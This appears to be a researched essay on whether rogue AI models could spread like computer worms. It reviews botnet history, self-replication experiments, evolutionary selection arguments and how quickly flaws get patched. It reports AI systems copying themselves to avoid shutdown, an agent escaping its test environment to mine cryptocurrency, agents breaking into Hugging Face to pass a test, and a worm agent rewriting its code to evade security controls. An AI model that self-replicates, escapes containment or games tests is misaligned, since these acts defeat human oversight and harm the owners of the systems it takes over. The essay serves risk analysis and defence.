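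Worms were still dangerous in May 2017, when a ransomware worm called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. WannaCry broke into computers using an exploit that had come from the US National Security Agency and leaked in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

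Luck stopped most of the outbreak on the first day. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for about $11, hoping to track the infections. The worm turned out to have a kill switch that stopped it if the address answered. Defenders can't count on an attacker making such a mistake, and removing the check took only a small change to the code. In August 2018, a WannaCry variant halted production at several factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

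### Taking over a botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under common control. Its operators need a way to send the devices orders, and defenders can block or take over that channel.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, built a botnet of several million Windows computers. Each day it calculated 250 web addresses from the date and checked them for instructions. Researchers worked out the calculation, and in early 2009 Microsoft, other companies and the bodies that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the addresses in advance. Conficker's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. The group blocked most of these too, but the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another.

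Conficker never carried out the huge attack that many people feared, but cleaning up the infected computers was much harder than blocking the attackers' commands to them. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million computers still infected, although the attackers had abandoned them. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

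Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that the number of infected devices initially doubled about every 75 minutes and peaked at about 600,000. In October 2016, an attack using Mirai made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Restarting a device removed the program, but unless the owner also changed the password, another infected device could break in again within minutes. Cohen had described this problem in 1987, when he wrote that removal has to be faster than reinfection.

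The FBI identified the three Americans who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty in 2017. But one of them had published the code the year before, and other criminals still use it to build their own versions.

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments, so unlike a true worm it needed people to open them. Its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware groups. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. American officials counted more than 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and the takedown. The infected computers still took commands from the servers, so in April German police were able to send them an update that removed Emotet. Emotet was back by November, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. In March 2022, the security company Lumen counted about 130,000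 infected computers.

### Kimwolf

Kimwolf grew even larger by getting around the protection that home routers provide. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report by the security company Synthient, dates Kimwolf's activity to August 2025 and estimates that it had infected more than two million devices by the end of the year. Two thirds were cheap Android TV boxes with no security, according to Krebs on Security (2026). XLab, a Chinese security company, counted 2.7 million internet addresses but put the number of devices at about 1.8 million, because the addresses assigned to homes change over time.

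A router normally keeps strangers from reaching a TV box. But many boxes and phone apps contain software that lets strangers send traffic through the household's connection, often without the owner's knowledge. Companies rent out millions of these connections. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet used connections from one such company, IPIDEA, to reach other devices in the same homes. After one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days.

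IPIDEA fixed the flaw in December, and Synthient made it public on January 2, 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes other botnets that copied its method and competed for the same devices. In March, American authorities seized servers and web addresses that controlled Kimwolf and three other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the suspected operators. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

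In May police arrested a 23-year-old man in Canada whom American prosecutors accuse of running the Kimwolf botnet. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) lists the records that led to him, including internet addresses, online accounts, payments and messages. But *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February. This version looks up its operators' current internet addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger stored on thousands of computers, so police can't remove them by seizing one server.

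The Sality botnet did not rely on a central server, because its infected computers communicated directly with one another. Authorities and security experts dismantled it after 23 years, according to Kapko (2026) in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. By then it was small, with just over 15,000 devices, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*.

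### What a reasoning worm might lack

Defenders had the most success against programs with a fixed exploit, a central command server or an author the police could arrest. A worm that could reason might have none of these weaknesses.

The most important limit on these worms was probably that their exploits were fixed. Once an owner had patched a server, no copy of Code Red could get in. A reasoning worm could look for another flaw, and different copies might find different ones, so no single patch or filter would stop them all. It might also respond to defenders while they were still at work, whereas Conficker's creators needed weeks to respond when defenders blocked its addresses.

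The worm might also need no command server if each copy could decide for itself what to do next. Defenders then couldn't remove it through its command servers, as German police did with Emotet. If the worm had started as a rogue AI, there might be no author to arrest and nobody who would abandon it when it stopped making money.

But reasoning takes far more memory and compute than Slammer, a 376-byte worm, needed. A cheap TV box can run Kimwolf but not a capable AI model, so a worm that relied on such a model would have to find much more powerful computers or use a model running elsewhere, whose provider could cut off its access.

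## Can AI systems copy themselves and spread?

To spread like a worm, an AI model has to find another computer, gain the right to run programs there, transfer its weights and get the model running. The new copy then has to repeat these steps. Strong models can now complete most or all of the steps in a laboratory, but small ones still make mistakes when combining them. In the main experiments, researchers told the models to spread and made at least one step easy.

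### From separate steps to whole copies

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the steps separately. It gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of nine groups. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of attempts would still score about 50%. This scoring rule is reasonable for a worm, which can often try again.

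The models could start copies on cloud computers, write self-propagating programs and steal weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies require of new customers and to set up copies that would last. UK AISI cautioned that a model that can do each task separately might still fail at the whole sequence. For example, if each of five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed about a third of the time.

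In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each to copy themselves without human help. They mainly chose open-weight models, because a system has no file to copy if its model's weights stay on the developer's servers. An attempt succeeded if it ended with a separate copy of the model and its tools running and answering queries. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights file) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

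With only ten attempts each, these rates are rough. A rate of 10% means one success, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The team had earlier reported rates of 50% and 90% for two models, and *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that work, found gaps in its statistics too. The models in the larger study also had an easy target, a container (a lightweight kind of virtual machine) that they had access to and on which the researchers had installed basic software. The models had to work out the procedure themselves, but they did not have to break through a real defence.

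### Adding the break-in

In a May 2026 study, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had models hack into other computers and install a model's weights there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed those of another model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. The 33% figure is the better measure of self-copying, because Opus installed a different model, which might have been unable to repeat the attack.

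Success rates at self-replication rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But the targets were weak. The blog Live in the Future notes that they ran web applications that a competent administrator would have patched, and that the agents needed no human approval for their commands. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to soft jelly.

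In June a team led from the University of Toronto went further and built a worm that kept spreading, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues). The team released one agent into an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated the experiment 15 times. On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some runs reached seven generations of copies. Growing from one agent to about 20 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half.

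The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Small models lose track of long tasks and repeat failed attempts, so the researchers built a program that took the model through the attack in stages. The program checked that each stage had succeeded before allowing the next, and gave the model only the information it needed at the time. Guan and colleagues think the program made up for much of what the model didn't know. They have withheld the model's name and many details of the program.

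Infected machines without a GPU sent their queries to infected machines that had one. This let the worm spread to devices far too weak to run the model, and it didn't depend on any single machine. But the copies on weak devices would be useless if defenders found all the GPU machines, which are fewer and usually have owners who watch them.

The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. Slammer and Code Red could not have done this. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls. The researchers had expected this kind of trouble, so they put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it.

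Every machine in the network had at least one exploitable vulnerability, and none had software that actively fought intruders. A real company has many well-protected machines, and a worm that kept trying to break into them would risk being detected. At the start, the worm could also use GPU machines outside the network. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

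### Fifteen television boxes

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a post describing experiments on whether a model could spread without such powerful machines. The experiments studied the cheap connected devices that botnets such as Kimwolf have long exploited. The post combines several tests that are easy to confuse.

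In the test that drew the most attention, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The test showed that the hardware could run the model, but not that the model could spread, because the researchers had installed it themselves.

In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to get a different model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to powerful gaming GPUs. Ordinary worms need a programmer to adapt them to each kind of device. When copies of the model left notes for their successors, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report.

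The test closest to a worm used GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 got a model running on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other, as 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* reported. However, the researchers had left the devices' debugging port open without a password, so Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound, as Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

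GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. As critics pointed out, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), it ran elsewhere and installed a model with eight billion parameters. So the devices didn't receive the model that could spread. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but still make mistakes when they combine them. A worm made of such models would probably die out after a generation or two.

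### Why an AI model is hard to copy

A model's weights are far larger than a typical worm. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, a common level of compression. That is about 35 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Uploading the weights over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take nearly an hour and a half. A worm could avoid the slow upload by having each newly infected computer download the weights from a public site, but the site could then block the file.

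Memory is a tighter limit. Each TV box had between one and four gigabytes, too little to hold the model, so the researchers split it across 15 boxes. Every token had to pass through all of them in turn. At 0.39 tokens a second, a task that requires 100,000 tokens takes about three days. If one household unplugs its box, the whole copy stops until another box takes over the missing part.

Smaller models fit on one device and run much faster, but they are less capable. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second and followed simple rules, but when he gave it a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A version with four billion parameters would not fit in the computer's free memory. Saxton used only six prompts on one computer, but his result illustrates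 how a worm would have to choose between a model small enough to fit on a device and one capable enough to hack.

Even a large network of TV boxes would provide little compute. Two million of them, about as many devices as Kimwolf had infected, could run roughly 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, those copies would produce at most as much output as about 40 Nvidia H100s, a type of GPU that large data centres use by the thousand. The network could still flood websites with traffic or try passwords, as ordinary botnets do, but it would be very little help to a rogue AI that needed to do difficult research.

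Copying also creates traffic that defenders can look for. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions multi-gigabyte transfers to new victims and unusual communication between infected machines. A worm could send its weights slowly to avoid attention, but it would then spread more slowly.

Some of these limits may weaken. New security cameras and video-conferencing equipment increasingly include chips designed to run small AI models, and developers keep making small models more capable. A worm that broke into a data centre would have far more compute. However, The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

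### Days instead of seconds

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to take days to double in number. According to Centrum.cz, getting a new copy running would take 28 to 51 hours with their smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one. If each copy can set up only one successor at a time, the worm can't double faster than that. The table shows how much it would grow before defenders responded.

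| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11-fold | 16,384-fold |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 645-fold |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 49-fold |

The Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and ran out of new machines to infect before anyone could respond. An AI worm that doubled every three days would need three weeks to grow as much as Slammer did in its first minute, and about 17 doublings, or 51 days, to grow from 15 TV boxes to two million.

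A worm that doubles in number every three days gives people time to act. Each copy produces a new one every 4.3 days on average, so defenders could stop the worm by removing the average copy in less time than that. With a worm like Code Red, they would have had only 20 minutes.

But removing copies within four days requires somebody to notice them, and hardly anyone checks a TV box for malware. Internet providers are better placed to help than owners. Anthropic suggests that providers warn customers with infected devices and temporarily limit their connections to a short list of safe websites. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that this approach worked well against Mirai. The approach might work even better against a worm that spreads slowly, if providers could detect the worm from its traffic.

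### Would a model do this unasked?

In the experiments described so far, the models were told to copy themselves or another model. The success rates therefore measure ability and are not evidence that a model would try this without being told to.

Pan and colleagues also looked for signs that AI systems were inclined to copy themselves. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being explicitly told to. In another, the researchers told the systems to avoid being shut down, and they did. Futurism describes a similar simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. These cases show that the behaviour can occur, but researchers had set up the situations to provoke it, so the results are a poor guide to how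 often it would occur in ordinary use.

A model would not need a desire to survive in order to copy itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to try to pass a test, and an agent might copy itself to finish a task sooner. Live Science mentions a 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent that takes other people's compute to mine cryptocurrency could also take it to run copies of itself.

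A criminal could also tell a model to spread. The resulting worm would be doing what its operator wanted, so it would not be a rogue AI in the sense used here, but it could become one if it kept spreading after he ordered it to stop. The model's safeguards are unlikely to prevent him from starting it. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm, and that almost any published method for removing its safeguards works.

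### The sceptics, and the end of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner. The October experiments don't come close to showing that. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the post technically interesting but accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He did not think that running a small model on cheap TVs amounted to a security crisis. He is right about the tests on TV boxes, which were the least informative. The trials on unfamiliar hardware are harder to dismiss, because they addressed a step that has always required a human programmer.

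Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish something dramatic, because it filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards. Canal thinks it's more likely that AI companies are worried about reckless competitors.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s and helped write the main study of the Mirai botnet, objects that the exploit in Anthropic's network test was trivial. He also doubts that "self-replicating" is the right word. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network, because that is easier than copying a whole model everywhere. He thinks AI would mainly change who does the work of building botnets, and therefore how much attacks cost.

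The objection to the word is fair, but a botnet like the one Bailey describes could still spread without human help. The Toronto-led worm already worked in much this way on machines without GPUs. Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive, and Canal would have guessed they would become a serious worry in the summer of 2027. So they disagree with Anthropic more about the consequences and the date than about whether models can replicate themselves. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, also quoted by Geo News, thinks the possibility is worth considering after the year's other incidents, but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

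Anthropic's claims are more cautious than some of the headlines. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," it wrote, in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV or oven* (2026). Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small models able to spread with their own weights may be possible soon after. But GLM-5.2 reached its level on devices with an open port, so a small model that matched it would still have to get past the passwords and patches on real devices.

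Open-weight models have continued to improve at hacking. In late October, Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) described tests of GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular. The model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of them. Irregular had first seen comparable progress in closed models less than a year earlier, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

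The attacks did not test self-copying, and they don't show how soon a model small enough to run on cheap hardware could do as well. GLM-5.3 may also be less skilled than some of its other scores suggest. When Irregular tested it on finding flaws planted in open-source software, it used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such memorization would help a worm much less on an obscure TV box whose software was not in the training data.

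## Would a rogue AI adapt faster than its defenders?

A virus changes because it makes mistakes when it copies its genes. A model's weights hardly change when a computer copies them. If the copying were as error-prone as HIV's, with one error in every 30,000 bits, a 13-gigabyte model would pick up about 3.5 million wrong bits with each copy. But a computer can check the copy's hash against the original's and fetch the file again if they differ. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of evolution, because these programs multiply without a source of variation.

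A rogue AI could work out what to change and why, rather than evolving by random mutation as pathogens do.

### How a rogue AI could change

An AI agent can adapt fastest by changing its plan. If one way into a computer is blocked, the agent can try another within a minute, using no more compute than before. But the new plan lasts only as long as the agent remembers it, unless the agent writes it down.

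Copies of an AI can learn from each other's notes and messages, which take seconds to read. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary points out that AI systems could inherit acquired traits this way, which biological organisms generally can't. Mistakes spread just as easily. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang notes that one agent on the Hugging Face message board passed on its false belief about the grader, and later agents accepted it. A weak model can also learn from notes which flaw to exploit, but notes can't make it much better at reasoning.

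A rogue AI could also adapt by retraining, which changes its weights, but this takes hours to weeks and much more hardware than running the model. Training a whole model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 26-billion-parameter model would therefore need 416 gigabytes to train, compared with 13 gigabytes to run in compressed form. Methods that use less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added parameters, which a single powerful GPU can often handle. The AI would also need something to learn from and a way to tell whether the new version was better. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly.

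A rogue AI could also replace its model with a better one trained by someone else. Downloading a 13-gigabyte model takes about 17 minutes at 100 megabits a second, so the pace of upgrades would depend mainly on how often developers released better open-weight models. A larger model might not fit on the machines the AI controlled. The new model might also not share the old one's goals, and the old one would then have to persuade it through the notes it left.

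### Does selection favour selfish AI?

A population of AI systems can change even if no single system does, because people copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this will tend to make AI selfish, meaning that it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, with or without intent.

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes. Companies already customize their AI models differently, developers build new models from old ones, and customers abandon models that do worse.

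Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy the competitor's approach. Competition also encourages companies to remove human checks that slow their agents down.

The speed of this process depends on how often companies replace their agents. If 1% of agents follow the looser rule and spread 5% faster per generation than the rest, they will make up half of all agents after about 94 generations. That is nearly eight years if companies replace their agents monthly, and about three months if they replace them daily.

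Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but say these are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have mostly selected dogs for docility. People also decide which AI systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

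The argument continued in *PNAS* in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either, and that a model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

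That is probably true of most models in use today. But training also selects for whatever developers happen to reward. OpenAI's training, for example, had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. It had selected for a trait the company did not want, even though no AI was evolving outside human control. Models have also copied themselves, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this has not so far been a result of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

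### Can well-behaved agents keep selfish ones out?

If selection does act on AI agents, the well-behaved ones might resist it by refusing to deal with the others. Chassang studies this with a game about farms. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, every farm meets one of the other kind at random, and if both agree to trade, each gets beer. A farm sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms then die, and the more a farm has invested, the more likely it is to take over the vacant land. A new farm inherits its parent's principles. Humans have no power in the game and receive only what the farms choose to send.

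Simple altruism collapses quickly. If every farm sends half its beer to humans and one farm starts keeping all of its own, that farm has twice as much to invest as any other and gains new land twice as fast. The altruistic farms keep trading with it and its descendants until few altruists remain.

Altruistic farms, which share with humans, could refuse to trade with farms that don't. But a farm that shares and trades with anybody does at least as well as one that refuses, so the farms that refuse can die out, and selfish farms can then spread. The altruists could add a second rule against trading with farms that trade with anybody, but a farm that ignores this rule also does at least as well as one that follows it. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can unravel, starting with the last. The solution is for farms to trade only with farms that have all the same rules, including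 this one.

Farms with this rule, the strict enforcers, can defeat a few invaders, because a selfish farm among them finds hardly anyone to trade with. But they lose when selfish farms become common. Let *u* be the share of farms that are selfish and *s* the share of beer that enforcers send to humans. Selfish farms can trade only with each other, so on average each invests *u*. Enforcers also trade only with each other and give away *s*, so each invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). The enforcers gain ground only if

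(1 − s)(1 − u) > u, or u < (1 − s) / (2 − s).

If enforcers send half their beer to humans, selfish farms can start winning when they make up just over a third of all farms. Once enforcers are in the minority, they have few trading partners and still give away half of what they make.

New selfish farms keep appearing by mutation, so eventually there will be enough of them to pass the limit. Recovery is much harder than takeover. In a population of ten farms, with half the beer going to humans, a single selfish farm has a 2.6% chance of replacing nine enforcers, while a single enforcer has about a 0.005% chance of replacing nine selfish farms.

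Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic enforcer. It shares with humans and refuses other partners, but only while its own kind has a large majority. When outnumbered, it survives by behaving like a selfish farm.

He then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short written constitution. The model revised it every round and, with a 25% chance, also rewrote one of its principles from scratch. Chassang ran ten simulations for each starting constitution.

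| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Amount sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuses partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Strict enforcement gave humans a larger share of the beer than the simpler refusal rule, but hardly any more beer, because the farms turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcement gave humans about a quarter more beer, though the evidence for that difference is only moderate, with ten runs each. The pragmatic farms in the simulation were also more generous than those in the theory, because their constitution required them to send humans 30% even when a partner did not share.

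Sharing declined under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6% to humans. In most of these farms, advice about seeds and growth gradually displaced the commitments to humans as the model revised the constitutions, but the farms did not become openly selfish. Chassang chose high rates of death and mutation to save money, so we can't infer much from the simulation about how many years such a decline would take.

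The model also assumes that every farm can read its partner's constitution before trading. A rogue agent could show a false constitution, or a genuine one that it ignored. Chassang suggests that agents could judge each other by their past choices instead, but recognizing a rogue agent from its behaviour is hard. Enforcement also works only if agents need each other, and a rogue AI that steals its compute may not need to trade. And people would have to trust that a pragmatic enforcer, which in the theory acts just like a selfish agent when outnumbered, would start sharing again later.

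### Weak safeguards and reserve models

Chassang also compares AI agents with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. A dose too weak to stop bacteria gives the partly resistant ones an advantage, and bacteria can pass resistance genes to each other, sometimes across species. Similarly, an agent that keeps running into a weak safeguard can learn to get around it and pass the method to unrelated models in a text file. Chassang concludes that laboratories testing agents under weak security put everyone else at risk. He wants experiments in bypassing safeguards to be overseen in a similar way to research on dangerous pathogens.

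A bacterium carries resistance in its genes and passes it on, but an AI agent's new trick disappears with the agent unless it leaves notes or somebody trains a model on what it did. Unlike doctors, developers can therefore stop the trick from being passed on by deleting the notes and keeping the transcripts out of training, provided the agent hasn't already copied them elsewhere.

The World Health Organization classifies some antibiotics as reserve drugs, for use when others are inadequate, so that bacteria have little chance to adapt. Chassang suggests holding back some AI models for monitoring and intervention in the same way. A rogue AI could not practise evading a monitor it had never encountered, but it could start learning once defenders used the monitor. A monitor trained much like the public models might also miss the same things they do.

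### How fast attackers exploit flaws

In computer security, attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Google's security researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

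That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months could lower it a lot. Attackers leave most flaws alone. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed.

### Why repairs take longer

Repairs often take much longer than attacks, as happened in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. A developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, when PHP mishandled data after running out of memory. Work on it stalled because nobody knew how to exploit it and the proposed fixes might have broken existing programs, according to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) on the Japanese technology site @IT. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and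 14 contractors.

On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools. A Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw 12 days later, on August 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The patch came out 71 days after that, on October 21. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a researcher at Wiz, another security company, said no attacker could have used the old bug before, "at least, not a human one".

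News of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that the first scan by a tool named after the flaws came ten hours before the scheduled release. About a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded through the next day was labeled defensive by its senders, so not all of the scanning was hostile.

A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They routinely do this within hours, according to Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*. A patch therefore protects owners who install it quickly and increases the danger to everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that when the PHP patch appeared, 73% of installations were running versions that no longer received regular support.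 The project published minimal fixes for some of these versions, but many owners had to wait for their hosting company.

The damage was smaller than many people had feared. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was hard to carry out on a real server. Some break-ins may still come to light. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an intruder who got into a US government-affiliated network through its firewall and obtained a service account's password, which patching alone would not invalidate.

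### AI-assisted repair

Defenders have tried to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI calls this kind of head start the "Defender's Window", the period before attackers have equally capable models.

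AI helped with the PHP repairs too. It checked reports and reproduced attacks, while people judged the reports and decided what to fix. Wiz used AI to test patches, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). But AI also makes reports easier to submit, and PHP's security team has had to handle more than 100 since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

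On November 19 the PHP Foundation released patches for 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. The security company Depthfirst had found one of the critical flaws with AI models tuned for security work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Another flaw had been public for 27 days, since October 23, but attackers could exploit it only under very unlikely conditions.

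AI can speed up the thinking on both sides, but thinking is a smaller part of a repair than of an attack. Suppose that diagnosing a flaw and writing a fix takes ten days, and that testing, coordinating and installing it takes another 60. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the total falls only from 70 days to 61. The same speedup would cut an attacker's work on an exploit from 12 days to little more than one. Defenders also have to get owners' permission and avoid breaking their programs, which a rogue AI would not have to do, and the maker of a cheap TV box may never release a patch.

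Defenders can sometimes act without waiting for owners. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, switched on protection against the October flaws about nine hours before they became public, including for non-paying customers. Such filters miss some attacks and cover only the sites behind them. Owners can also disconnect a system until they repair it. Britain took 32 government services offline that week, largely as a precaution. Disconnecting stops attacks from the internet immediately, but few organizations could tolerate doing it every time AI found another critical flaw.

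## Would defenders stay more capable than a rogue AI?

Defenders who are slow to repair flaws can still win if they are far more capable than the attacker, as most states are when they fight gangs. Whether people would have that advantage over a rogue AI depends on which AI goes rogue. An old or open-weight model would be weaker than the best systems defenders can use, while a copy of the best model would match those systems. A rogue AI might also be more capable than any AI the defenders trust.

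### Older and open-weight models

An open-weight model is the easiest kind to lose control of, because anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than just close enough that chance could explain the difference.

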